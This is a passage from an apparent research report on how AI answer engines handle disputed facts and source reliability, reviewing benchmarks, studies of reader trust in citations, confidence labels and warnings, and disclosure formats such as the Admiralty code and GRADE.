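Models usually acknowledge a dispute when it is well known. *DebateQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024 on questions such as whether birth order influences personality, without mentioning that the questions were debatable. GPT-4o acknowledged a debate in about 95% of its answers, and the weakest model did so in more than 70%.

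Their other measure tests whether an answer covers the main viewpoints. The researchers wrote out several viewpoints for each question, with GPT-4's help, and calculated

perspective diversity = PPL(viewpoint 1 | answer) + PPL(viewpoint 2 | answer) + …

PPL is perplexity, which is low when a small language model, given the answer, assigns high probability to the viewpoint's wording. A lower total is better. The five best-scoring models also wrote the longest answers, so a two-sentence overview would probably score badly even if its sentences were well chosen.

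Models do much worse with disputed facts on unremarkable subjects. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) used passages that Wikipedia's editors had marked as contradictory. For example, three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse according to one passage, but only two according to another. An answer counted as correct only if it gave both claims, made the contradiction clear and preferred neither. On 48 questions whose answers were graded by people, GPT-4 succeeded 6.3% of the time and Llama 3 70B 10.4%.

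Prompting the models to watch for contradictions raised Llama's score to 43.8% but GPT-4's only to 10.4%. Llama did far better when the contradiction was explicit (60.0%) than when it had to be inferred (17.6%), for example by subtracting the Lusitania's dead from the number aboard to get the number of survivors.

Newer tests suggest that the problem persists. Fane and Surdeanu, in *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, tested four models on 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. None of the models acknowledged the disputes reliably, and reasoning hurt more than it helped. In August 2026, Pan, Lu and colleagues, in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, asked 32 models about obscure facts for which they had found two documented answers. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both answers to 52.4% of the questions and only one answer to most of the others. Models were more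 likely to recall both answers when the less common one appeared on more web pages.

The models in that test had no search tool, and retrieval might have supplied the missing answer. But giving both answers isn't always best. One question asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth, which websites give as either 26 or 27 August 1910. One of those dates must be wrong, and a reader would want to know which.

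### When a score rewards doubt

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measured how often models take one side when their sources are divided. Software splits an answer into claims and checks each claim against every retrieved page. One score is the share of claims that at least one page supports and at least one contradicts. The other averages this ratio over all claims:

ratio = contradicting pages ÷ (supporting pages + contradicting pages)

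Lower is better for both scores. An answer can lower its scores by acknowledging the disagreement, because a page counts as supporting a claim if it supports any part of the claim. For example, a page about allergies contradicts "everyone should get vaccinated" but supports "most people should get vaccinated, with exceptions for some allergies".

The researchers had GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3 32B write short reports from pages that disagreed. With an ordinary prompt, between 51% and 54% of the claims were supported by some pages and contradicted by others. Instructions to hedge, attribute claims and mention conflicts changed that share by less than two percentage points. However, the score may penalise careful attribution. If a report states that one review found a benefit and another found none, the software may treat these as two separate claims, each contradicted by the other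 review.

The score also gives every page equal weight. If nine medical reviews support a claim and one crank's website contradicts it, the claim counts as conflicting, and an answer could improve its score by mentioning that website. DebateQA has a similar weakness. Its illustration of how the researchers collected viewpoints includes the explanation that extraterrestrials made crop circles. An answer that omits this explanation would lose marks for perspective diversity. Xu, Qi and colleagues themselves warn that developers could use their measures to build models that present settled facts as open debates.

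### False balance and false consensus

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one. False balance often comes from journalists' commendable habit of reporting both sides. The habit works for opinions but misleads when the question has a verifiable answer, such as whether Barack Obama was born in Hawaii.

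False consensus is the opposite error. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a political version, in which a writer presents a partisan view as universally accepted without evidence that it is. An answer makes the same mistake if it dates the fortress to the ninth century without mentioning the archaeologists who favour the eleventh.

Models might drift into false balance to please a sceptical user. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether models retreat from the scientific consensus when users express doubt about it, and found that they generally don't. But some models held firm only by accident, and their resistance didn't carry over reliably to later turns of a conversation or to other subjects.

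Asking several chatbots doesn't reveal whether a consensus exists either. *MillStone* (2025) found that models agreed almost unanimously on 24.3% of the controversial issues it tested. A person who consulted three chatbots about one of those issues could easily mistake their agreement for agreement among experts. On other questions, models often disagree. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by the fact-checking company Lenz Research, five leading models disagreed on 63% of 1,000 claims submitted by users.

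### AI Overviews on conspiracy theories

Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian centre that studies automated decision-making, measured false balance in a deployed answer engine. For a week in January 2026, they collected Google results on two conspiracy theories. One holds that aircraft trails are "chemtrails", part of a secret programme to modify the weather or climate. The other holds that "15-minute cities", an urban planning model, are a plot to monitor and control residents. Some searches were neutral, such as "15-minute cities", and others used believers' language, such as "15 minute city segregation".

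In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam report that AI Overviews for conspiratorial searches generally rejected the theories, but often called them misinformation without explaining why they were wrong. 12.5% of the overviews on 15-minute cities presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The researchers deliberately included believers' wording in their searches, so this figure is not an error rate for ordinary searches.

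One overview, for a search that combined 15-minute cities, smart cities and "control", ended with the claim that control "is where critics focus their backlash, blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". "Critics" could include both residents who dislike a traffic scheme and people who believe in a global plot. A better answer would separate the two groups, report the residents' objections as opinions, and state that there is no evidence for the plot.

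Overviews about chemtrails rarely mentioned the conspiracy theory. Google had already demoted problematic results on the subject after criticism in 2015, and Kasianenko and colleagues consider this evidence that Google could do more on newer theories. But an accurate overview that never addresses the theory could seem to confirm it. *Searching for the Truth?* (Kasianenko, Gardam and colleagues, 2025) reports that believers often cite real research on geoengineering, the deliberate modification of the climate, as proof of the conspiracy. *How Google Search and AI Overviews Respond to Query Variations* (Bruns, 2025) describes an earlier stage of the research, in which a search for "fake clouds" could produce a general overview of geoengineering.

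Google told The Conversation, the news site that first published the researchers' article, that the vast majority of AI Overviews are accurate and that they are meant to match web content to the words in a query, much as traditional search does. This matching may be part of the problem, because a search that includes "control" favours pages that discuss control.

### Three answers to one health question

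Cattan and colleagues give three retrieved passages for the question "Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes?" According to the first, a few small studies found that intermittent fasting led to weight loss and reduced the need for insulin in people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes. The second advises people with diabetes against intermittent fasting. The third describes fasting as an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes.

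The passages don't show who wrote them. Suppose that the two favourable ones come from medical reviews that rely on mostly the same studies, and that the warning comes from a dietitians' association. An answer engine could combine them in three ways:

| Method | Answer | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | "Fasting is moderately beneficial for people with diabetes." | The text of the passages |
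| Listing sides | "Some sources recommend fasting for people with diabetes, while others advise against it." | Each passage's position |
| Weighing the evidence | "In a few small studies, people with diabetes who fasted lost weight and needed less insulin. Two reviews, based largely on those studies, are favourable, one of them only about type 2. A dietitians' association advises people with diabetes not to try it." | The kind and size of the studies, whether the reviews share them, which patients they cover, and who gave the warning |

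Averaging makes sense when several sources have measured the same quantity, such as the height of a mountain, by similar methods. Here it produces a claim that none of the passages contains and drops the warning. A citation check might catch the error, but a lenient judge could accept "beneficial" as partly supported.

The list of sides is accurate but gives readers no way to choose between them. Readers might count two sources against one, even though the two reviews add little to each other. ConflictScore has the same limitation. Two pages support the claim that fasting is beneficial and one contradicts it, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 3, or about 0.33, whether or not the reviews share their evidence.

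The weighed answer also shows that the sources may not contradict each other. The reviews are about whether fasting works, while the association's advice is about whether people should try it. Both could be right, because a diet that reduces a person's need for insulin may be dangerous if they keep taking their usual dose.

To weigh the sources, the system would have to open the pages and follow their references, because the short passages leave out most of the information it needs. It should also match its wording to the evidence it has found. If it has found two favourable reviews, it can say that two reviews were favourable, but to say "most doctors agree" it would need something like a survey of doctors or a statement from a representative medical body.

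Telling a model which of its claims are disputed can make it more accurate, but the model still has to judge which sources to trust. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues told models which claims in their first answers had conflicting evidence and asked them to answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions rose from 84.9% to 89.0%. But one model, which had correctly answered that it is legal to chew gum in Singapore and that only importing and selling it are banned, switched to the wrong answer because several authoritative-looking pages described chewing it as illegal too.

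### Who counts as an informed dissenter?

An answer can't mention everyone who disagrees, so a system needs a way to decide whose disagreement matters. Academic style is a poor guide. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers built versions of ChatGPT that answered from fringe papers on the online archive viXra. The answers were fluent and detailed enough that they would probably have convinced non-specialists.

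Institutional standing is a better guide, but it excludes some people who should count. Xu, Qi and colleagues took their viewpoints only from certain types of web address, such as .gov, .edu and .org, and they acknowledge that this probably under-represents marginalised and non-Western views. The restriction also didn't exclude claims about extraterrestrials, since their example source on crop circles is a page on a university's website.

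A more useful test is whether the dissenter has relevant knowledge and addresses the evidence that persuaded everyone else. The archaeologist who favours the eleventh century passes because he or she excavated the site and proposed another reading of the same walls. A famous physicist who rejects the date without studying the fortress fails. People without credentials can pass the test when they know the matter at first hand. For example, patients who report a side effect that the trials missed know their symptoms, though not necessarily the cause.

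Some disputes are about who has the authority to settle the question. Fane and Surdeanu point out that a factual question can have several legitimate answers, depending on whose sources and authorities a person recognises. An answer about such a claim should name the authorities on each side, because "some dispute this" doesn't tell readers whose authority each position relies on.

A dissenting view can also be worth mentioning even if it isn't a serious rival. *A Multi-Axial Mindset for Ontology Design Lessons from Wikidata's Polyhierarchical Structure* (2025) describes how Wikidata gives the scientific figure for the Earth's age, about 4.5 billion years, and records that Young Earth creationists dispute it. Where statements conflict, Wikidata marks the one with strong scientific support as preferred. An answer engine could use one sentence to mention the dispute and say which figure has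 strong scientific support, or omit the dispute when someone only wants the age.

### When to decline

A system can decline to give a verdict and still be informative. If someone asks whether the United States should keep the penny, the system can set out the costs and the main arguments without choosing a side. According to *MillStone*, most models rarely refuse to take a position on such questions. Claude Opus 4 was an exception, possibly because Anthropic trained it not to share political views.

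An answer engine is also right to decline when the evidence is too poor to support an answer. For the invented Texas energy company, it could have written that it found no information apart from the company's own website. That would have been more useful than a confident description or no answer at all. Models may need specific training to do this, since they seldom abstain even in tests that offer the option.

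Some requests call for a fuller refusal. Xu, Qi and colleagues removed hateful viewpoints, such as arguments for segregation based on racial superiority, from their reference answers. They count a refusal as a failure in their measures, but note that it may be a deliberate safeguard.

Controversy alone is a weak reason to refuse to answer when good evidence exists. If Google showed no overview for searches about 15-minute cities, readers would still see the ordinary results, which in the ADM+S study included YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting the conspiracy theory.

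## How do readers respond to citations, labels and warnings?

An answer engine can weigh its sources well and still leave readers unsure how much to believe. Companies mostly rely on links to help them, and researchers have also tested confidence marks, ratings and warnings. Many of these experiments ask whether a design raises trust. A better test is whether it calibrates trust, so that people believe right answers more often than wrong ones:

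calibration gap = agreement with right answers − agreement with wrong answers

Suppose readers accept 70% of an answer engine's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. If adding links raises both figures to 80%, readers trust the engine more but are no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Links raise trust, sometimes in wrong answers

In spring 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults Google AI Overviews' answers to nine queries, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025). Some participants saw the answers with links, and others saw the same text without them. All participants rated each answer they saw from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a trust score.

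Links raised trust by 0.09 points. In some answers, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one, and this made no significant difference. They concluded that links raise trust even when they are invalid. But no answer had more than one bad link, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react if every link were bad.

Two of the nine answers were wrong from the start. One, about how governments fight inflation, included remedies for deflation, such as raising government spending. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", and opening that link would have revealed the mistake, but adding the links significantly raised trust in this answer too. The other, about adult vaccines, misreported its source on who needs a booster, and adding links did not significantly change trust in it.

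In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a GPT-4 chatbot their own questions. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations, and could see a cited page's address by hovering over the citation number. For some people, the citations were random pages from other participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones.

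Neither experiment measured the calibration gap. Li and Aral compared different presentations of the same text, and Ding and colleagues didn't check which of the chatbot's answers were right.

### When links help people spot a wrong answer

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, did measure both sides of the gap. In August 2024, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI system called Theta suggested an answer, which was wrong half the time. Some suggestions came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The last column is calculated from the published figures:

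| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Without explanations or links, people agreed more with Theta's wrong answers than with its right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a design meant to calibrate trust should.

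Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so some of that difference may reflect how careful they were.

The links in this experiment, which came from Perplexity, were unusually good. The researchers found that all were real and relevant, and that they tended to be accurate, so a link beside a wrong answer often contradicted it. The ferry timetable likewise contradicted the answer about bicycles, but in the case of the Cwmbran roundabouts, the page shown with the answer repeated the hoax. Links can help readers spot an answer that misreports a good source, but they help much less when the answer accurately reports a bad one.

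Experts may also trust citations too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a 2026 study of physicians, warns that doctors may rely more on wrong advice when a citation appears to support it. The evidence is weak because one of the study's main analyses covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers rated how well the citations supported the advice instead of varying that support experimentally.

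### How often people open the sources

People open cited pages even less often outside experiments. In 2025, Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used browsing data shared voluntarily by 900 American adults. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which appears to use the same data, reports that people clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on 1% of their visits to pages with an overview. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

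The difference between 8% and 15% remained after the researchers allowed for the type of query, but the data are observational. Google tends to show overviews for questions that a short answer can settle, and people might have clicked less on those searches even without an overview. The researchers also recorded at most three cited sources per overview, so they may have missed some clicks. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites a separate analysis in which a median of 80% of searches with an AI Overview ended without a click, compared with 60% of searches without one.

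People describe their own habits differently. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI chatbots at least once a month, and 94.7% said they checked the answers sometimes but not always. Both results could be true, since people can check an answer by searching again or asking a friend, and many answers aren't worth checking. But 1% is low enough that designers shouldn't count on readers discovering from the page itself that it is satire or an advertisement.

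Citations may even replace checking. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) observed 20 people using Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy to them without making them feel they needed to open the sources. Those who did check facts often went to the same sources Copilot had used, which would confirm any errors in them.

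Showing source details by default may get people to look at them more. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) asked 394 people to research a controversial question with a chatbot and write a short essay. The instructions told them to use credible information, so they had more reason than most users to look at the sources. When cards showing each source's title, site and an extract were always visible, people moved the mouse over source information about 24 to 27 times on average, compared with 4 to 5 times when the details were hidden until someone asked for them. Some of the difference may be accidental, because it is easy to move the mouse across a large card without meaning to.

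People averaged fewer than one click each in all four layouts. They clicked least, 0.32 times on average, when hovering over a citation opened a preview, perhaps because the preview gave them enough information. Displaying the cards beside the text shifted people's opinions towards the claim they were researching, compared with showing no sources. He and Liu didn't assess whether the answers justified that shift, so the layout may have made the answers more persuasive without making readers better at judging them.

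Reminding people to think critically hasn't clearly worked either. *MetaCues* (2026) tested a system that gave people such reminders as they searched with AI. Among 146 participants, those who saw the reminders clicked more links and spent more time outside the chat on average, but neither difference was statistically significant.

These results support putting the most important facts about a source where readers can see them without clicking. Whether readers draw the right conclusions depends on what the facts are and how they are worded.

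### Colours that show doubt

Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting. Green meant that Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange. On average, highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points, and people spent about five seconds less on each answer.

The paper's detailed results don't support the claim in its abstract that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low. Trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange highlighting than for answers with both colours. If the two versions were about equally common, orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points, while the two colours together left it almost unchanged. No group saw green alone, so the experiment can't show the effect of marking only high confidence.

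Some of the lost trust was deserved, because the researchers highlighted in orange the statements for which they had found conflicting evidence online, and readers should be more doubtful of those. Highlighting lowered trust in both of the faulty answers, about inflation and vaccines, but also in the answers about taxes, healthcare and climate change. Without a comparison between right and wrong answers, we can't tell whether the colours made readers more discerning or just more suspicious.

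Other experiments suggest that warnings can make readers more sceptical of right and wrong answers alike. Warren and colleagues describe one in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. *PaperTrail* (2026), reviewing similar work, reports that marking uncertain words or withholding direct answers often slowed people down without reliably improving which answers they relied on. Pradhan and Goley saw similar blanket scepticism in models that they had told to verify statistics.

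### Confidence labels and source icons

The largest test of such designs is the main experiment by Warren and colleagues, published in October 2026. In June 2025 they showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong. One told people to water a snake plant every day, and another gave a maximum daily dose of the drug about three times too high.

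Each participant saw one answer in one of six designs:

- no indicator
- a label saying high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons with a sentence about confidence, such as "Plant experts agree on this approach"

On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63. They could barely tell the two apart, and none of the designs made much difference to this. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two designs differed significantly in how accurate people thought the answers were. People trusted answers with the plain confidence label or source icons slightly more than answers with a percentage.

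When the researchers then revealed whether the answer was right, the designs' effects on trust disappeared. This is weak evidence against the designs, because nobody needs an indicator after learning the truth. The effects were small even before the reveal, which is a more serious problem.

The wording of the indicators did matter a little. Readers rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. This 0.15-point gap is about as large as the gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers. The researchers had assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, and the two effects roughly added together. How well an indicator calibrates trust therefore depends on how well the system can tell good answers from bad. A mark that was always right would have doubled the gap between right and wrong answers to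 about 0.3 points, and one that was always wrong would have removed it.

Readers also have to understand what the mark means. The researchers interviewed eight people about a confidence percentage. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One person assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to check it again. A reliability score beside a source could cause the same confusion.

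This experiment probably underestimates what indicators can do. Participants saw a single static image, couldn't open the sources and had no decision to make. Someone who has used the same labels for months may have learned which ones to take seriously.

### Ratings and satire labels outside AI answers

Researchers have tested labels on news and social media for longer. In 2022, Aslett, Guess and colleagues reported an experiment in which some participants installed NewsGuard's browser extension, which puts a rating beside links in search results and social media feeds. The researchers surveyed 3,337 Americans and tracked the browsing of 968. After three weeks, they detected no average change in how much news people read from low-quality sites, and the ratings didn't reduce belief in popular false claims about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The people who had been reading the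 most misinformation showed signs of improvement.

The average effect may be weak partly because most people seldom visit unreliable news sites, so the ratings could change little about what they read. Users of answer engines, however, don't choose the sources and may get a claim from a site they would never have visited.

Labels on individual false posts have done better. In 2024, Martel and Rand combined 21 experiments involving 14,133 participants and found that warnings lowered belief in false posts by 27.6% on average. In the experiments, a high proportion of the false posts carried labels, which a real fact-checking service would struggle to achieve.

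The clearest evidence for a genre label comes from a 2019 experiment by Garrett and Poulsen, who compared the effects of flagging false political posts as disputed by fact-checkers, as disputed by other users, or as coming from a self-described humour publisher. The humour flag worked best, lowering belief and willingness to share, especially among people inclined to believe the post. The researchers found no evidence that the other two flags helped. With only 218 participants, the experiment could easily have missed modest benefits, and a much larger body of later evidence suggests that fact-checkers' warnings do work.

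The humour flag may have done well because it shows readers what the publisher was trying to do and lets them work out for themselves whether the claim is true. They don't have to accept someone else's verdict on a claim they like.

### What readers infer from a missing label

Labelling some items can change what people believe about the rest. In 2020, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues called this the implied truth effect. In an experiment with 5,271 people, warnings on some false headlines modestly lowered belief in those headlines, but people who saw the warnings rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did.

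This inference can be quite rational. Suppose a feed contains 100 true headlines and 100 false ones, and fact-checkers tag 30 of the false ones. Of the 170 headlines without a tag, 100 are true:

share of untagged headlines that are true = 100 ÷ 170 ≈ 59%

A reader who sees no tag on a headline should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that it is true from 50% to 59%. Readers who overestimate how many false headlines fact-checkers catch will raise it too far. A reader who assumes that they catch 80 of the 100 false headlines would put the chance at 100 ÷ 120, or about 83%.

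In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues asked people which headlines they would share, and also marked some true headlines as verified. This eliminated and slightly reversed the effect, presumably because readers could now tell that nobody had checked the unmarked headlines.

Labels on AI-generated images can cause a similar problem. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which such labels reduced belief in false claims paired with AI images. But the labels also made people more inclined to believe false claims paired with human-made images, and less inclined to believe true claims paired with labeled images. People were treating a label about how an image was made as evidence of whether the claim was true.

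### Labels that make readers less careful

Reassuring-sounding labels also have risks. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that something must be right because it is traditional. Each participant saw either the same authorship label on every comment or no labels at all.

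Comments with fallacies scored an average of 2.40 without a label and 3.35 with the label "written by human". Sound comments scored about 3.8 whatever the label, so the gap between the two shrank from about 1.4 points to 0.5. People who saw this label, or a label for human writing with AI assistance, also finished about three minutes sooner. They seem to have taken human authorship as a reason to read less critically.

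A label can also lead people to underrate good text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that adults in a representative British sample thought an article less accurate when it was labelled "AI-generated", even though the label gave no information about the article's quality.

A label such as "government source" or "peer-reviewed" might have the same effect as the label "written by human". The label would usually be a good reason to trust a source more, but readers might then overlook a weak argument or a statistic that can't be right. Nobody seems to have tested this in an answer engine.

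### How much carries over to AI answers?

No published experiment appears to have labelled the genre or reliability of each source inside an AI answer. Warren and colleagues came closest, with a version that combined source icons with a sentence about confidence. For the plant question, the low-confidence sentence included the words "Not many sources list these same instructions". Readers could learn from this that few sources agreed, but not whether those sources were botanists, shops or people joking. People rated this version highest for giving them enough information to judge the answer, but it didn't make the answer seem significantly more or less accurate than the other versions did.

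The result for satire labels probably carries over best to AI answers. Someone who learns that the claim about Cape Breton's time zone comes from a parody site has good reason to reject it, whether it appears in a feed or an AI answer. But the label's position may matter more in an AI answer, because people read the claim in the text and may miss a label beside the link. In a feed, the label is attached to the post they are reading.

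The implied truth effect could also carry over to AI answers, and might be worse there. If an answer cites six pages and marks one as a forum post, readers may assume that the system has checked the other five, when it may have no information about them because so many sites are unrated. The remedy that Pennycook and colleagues tested suggests marking unassessed sources separately, but no one has shown that readers of AI answers would notice or understand such a mark.

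Answer engines can't simply reuse familiar search labels either. *From Tool to Teacher* (2026) argues that labels such as "Highly Cited" rarely include an explanation of their origin or meaning, so readers have to guess. A page can be highly cited because it is authoritative or because many others are refuting it.

Companies may have little incentive to find out which labels work. *Unspectacular Feed* also describes a study of news sites in which detailed disclosures of AI use led people to check sources more often but reduced trust and subscriptions. A company that judged the disclosures by subscriptions would drop them, even if they made readers better at spotting errors.

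A useful experiment would separately vary whether the answer is right, whether its sources are good, and whether the labels describe those sources correctly, then measure what people believe or do. The physician study proposes a similar design for citations, pairing right and wrong advice with evidence that supports it, contradicts it or only matches the topic. For genre labels, the most informative cases would be wrong answers that accurately repeat a joke or an advertisement, because the cited page agrees with the answer and the label may be the reader's only warning.

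## What forms can disclosure take, and what do products show today?

An answer engine can describe a source in the sentence that uses it, beside the link, or in a note about the whole answer. It can also drop a doubtful source without telling anyone. Each form divides the work of judging sources differently between the system and the reader:

| Form | What the system must know | What the reader must do |
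|---|---|---|
| Silent filtering (leaving a source out) | Whether the source is good enough for the question | Trust the selection |
| In-text attribution | Who made the claim, and how they would know | Decide how far to believe that person |
| Genre label | What kind of document the page is | Notice the label and apply it to the claim |
| Reliability rating | How often the source is right on the subject | Understand what the rating measures |
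| Source preview | The site's name, the page's title and perhaps an extract | Look at the preview and recognise the site |
| Note on the evidence as a whole | How the sources relate to one another, and what is missing | Read the note and adjust their confidence |

A source preview is the easiest to build, because the search system already has the name and title. In Budaraju's example, hovering over a link about renewing a passport shows the US State Department's name, which is all most people need. But a preview of the page behind the advice to eat rocks would have shown ResFrac's name instead of The Onion's.

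A note on the evidence is much harder to produce because the system has to read and compare the sources. Silent filtering requires no effort from readers but gives them no chance to notice a mistake.

### One answer in three forms

Suppose someone asks whether they can swim in Alder Reservoir, and whether the council is really going to heat it. The system retrieves three pages, all invented for this example. The water company's safety page bans swimming all year because of strong currents near the outlets. A forum user describes swimming from the north shore most Sundays. A satirical website announces that the council will heat the water to 28°C next spring.

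An answer that gives all three the same voice might read, "You can't swim in the reservoir because of strong currents, although the north shore is fine on Sundays. The council will heat the water to 28°C next spring." Here is the same answer in three of the forms:

| Form | Answer |
|---|---|
| Silent filtering | "Swimming in the reservoir is against the rules all year because of strong currents near the outlets. I found no reliable information about plans to heat it." |
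| In-text attribution | "The water company bans swimming all year because of strong currents near the outlets. One person on a local forum reports swimming from the north shore most Sundays. The story about heating the water comes from a satirical website." |
| Genre labels | "Swimming in the reservoir is against the rules all year because of strong currents near the outlets [official page]. People swim from the north shore on Sundays [forum post]. The council will heat the water to 28°C next spring [satire]." |

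The filtered answer is short and safe, but the person who asked about the heating has probably seen the satirical article and still doesn't know it was a joke. Leaving out the forum post does little harm here, though the post might be the only source for someone asking whether anyone enforces the ban.

In-text attribution answers both parts of the question, provided the system has recognised the satire. The labelled version is the worst of the three, even though every label is correct, because its last sentence states a falsehood as fact and corrects it only with one word in brackets. Labels work better beside prose that doesn't assert the doubtful claim.

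### Grading the source and the claim separately

Military intelligence officers have long had to pass on reports that they could not fully trust. Many use the Admiralty code, named after the department that once ran the British navy. NATO has its own version. A letter grades the source and a number grades the information:

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
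| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability unknown | 6: truth unknown |

An officer might give a grade of B5 to a local newspaper's April Fools' item about parking permits for dogs. The B is because the newspaper is usually right about council business, and the 5 is because the claim is improbable. That mismatch is a good reason to check the date on the page, and a single combined score would hide it.

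The grades F and 6 distinguish a lack of evidence from a bad record. When the invented Texas energy company's website first appeared, it would have been graded F because it had no track record, rather than E, which would have meant that it had already been wrong many times.

The code has no grade for genre, so B5 doesn't show whether the newspaper was joking or mistaken. A grade of 1 also requires independent confirmation, which is hard to establish on the web. People also struggle to judge the source and the claim separately. US Army researchers found in the 1960s that the grades mostly came in matching pairs, such as B2 or C3. A language model that assigned both grades at once might do the same.

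Few readers would understand "B5" beside a link. An answer engine could use the grades internally and put the result into words, such as "The newspaper is usually reliable, but this claim is unlikely and no other source confirms it."

### Describing the evidence as a whole

US intelligence agencies also describe their sources in words. Intelligence Community Directive 206, which the Director of National Intelligence revised in 2015, sets sourcing rules for the reports that analysts send to officials. Besides citations, it provides for source descriptors, which are short accounts of factors that affect a source's quality, such as the source's access to the information, its motives and possible bias, and the information's age.

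The directive also provides for a source summary statement, which assesses the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole and identifies those most important to the conclusions. For the reservoir, it might read, "The ban comes from the company that runs the reservoir. The claim that people swim there rests on one anonymous post, and we found no genuine source for the heating plan." A reader given only three links would not have learned how little evidence there was for each part.

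In medicine, many panels that write treatment guidelines use a more formal method called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence about each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies are prone to bias, have conflicting or imprecise results, or address a slightly different question, or if unfavourable studies seem to have gone unpublished. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect.

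Rating each outcome separately would help with the question about fasting and diabetes. A few small trials might give fairly good evidence that fasting leads to weight loss but include too few people to show how often it causes dangerously low blood sugar. One rating for the whole answer, or for the journal that published the trials, would hide that difference. GRADE also rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation, because a panel may strongly advise against a risky treatment even when the evidence is weak.

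An answer engine could assign such a rating itself only if it knew how each study was designed and carried out. It would usually do better to find a published review that has already applied GRADE, and report the review's rating and date.

### What newsrooms expect

Journalists mostly disclose their sources within the sentence. In 2025, the BBC and the EBU turned newsroom standards into criteria for AI answers, in a companion to their review of four assistants. According to *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), a good answer to a question about the news meets four criteria:

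- **Accuracy.** Facts, names, dates and quotations are right.
- **Context.** The answer includes the facts and viewpoints that readers need, and conveys how certain each claim is.
- **Opinion and fact.** The answer attributes opinions clearly and marks any judgements of its own.
- **Sourcing.** The key claims have suitable sources, which the answer describes accurately and readers can easily check.

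The sourcing criterion covers the affiliations of sources as well as their names. A Gemini answer about how long Vladimir Putin had been president cited only two Kremlin pages and one from the Russian embassy in Ireland. The reviewer pointed out that the answer omitted that Putin owed his long rule to two constitutional changes in his favour. An "official page" label would have been accurate for all three sources but might have made the answer look better than it was.

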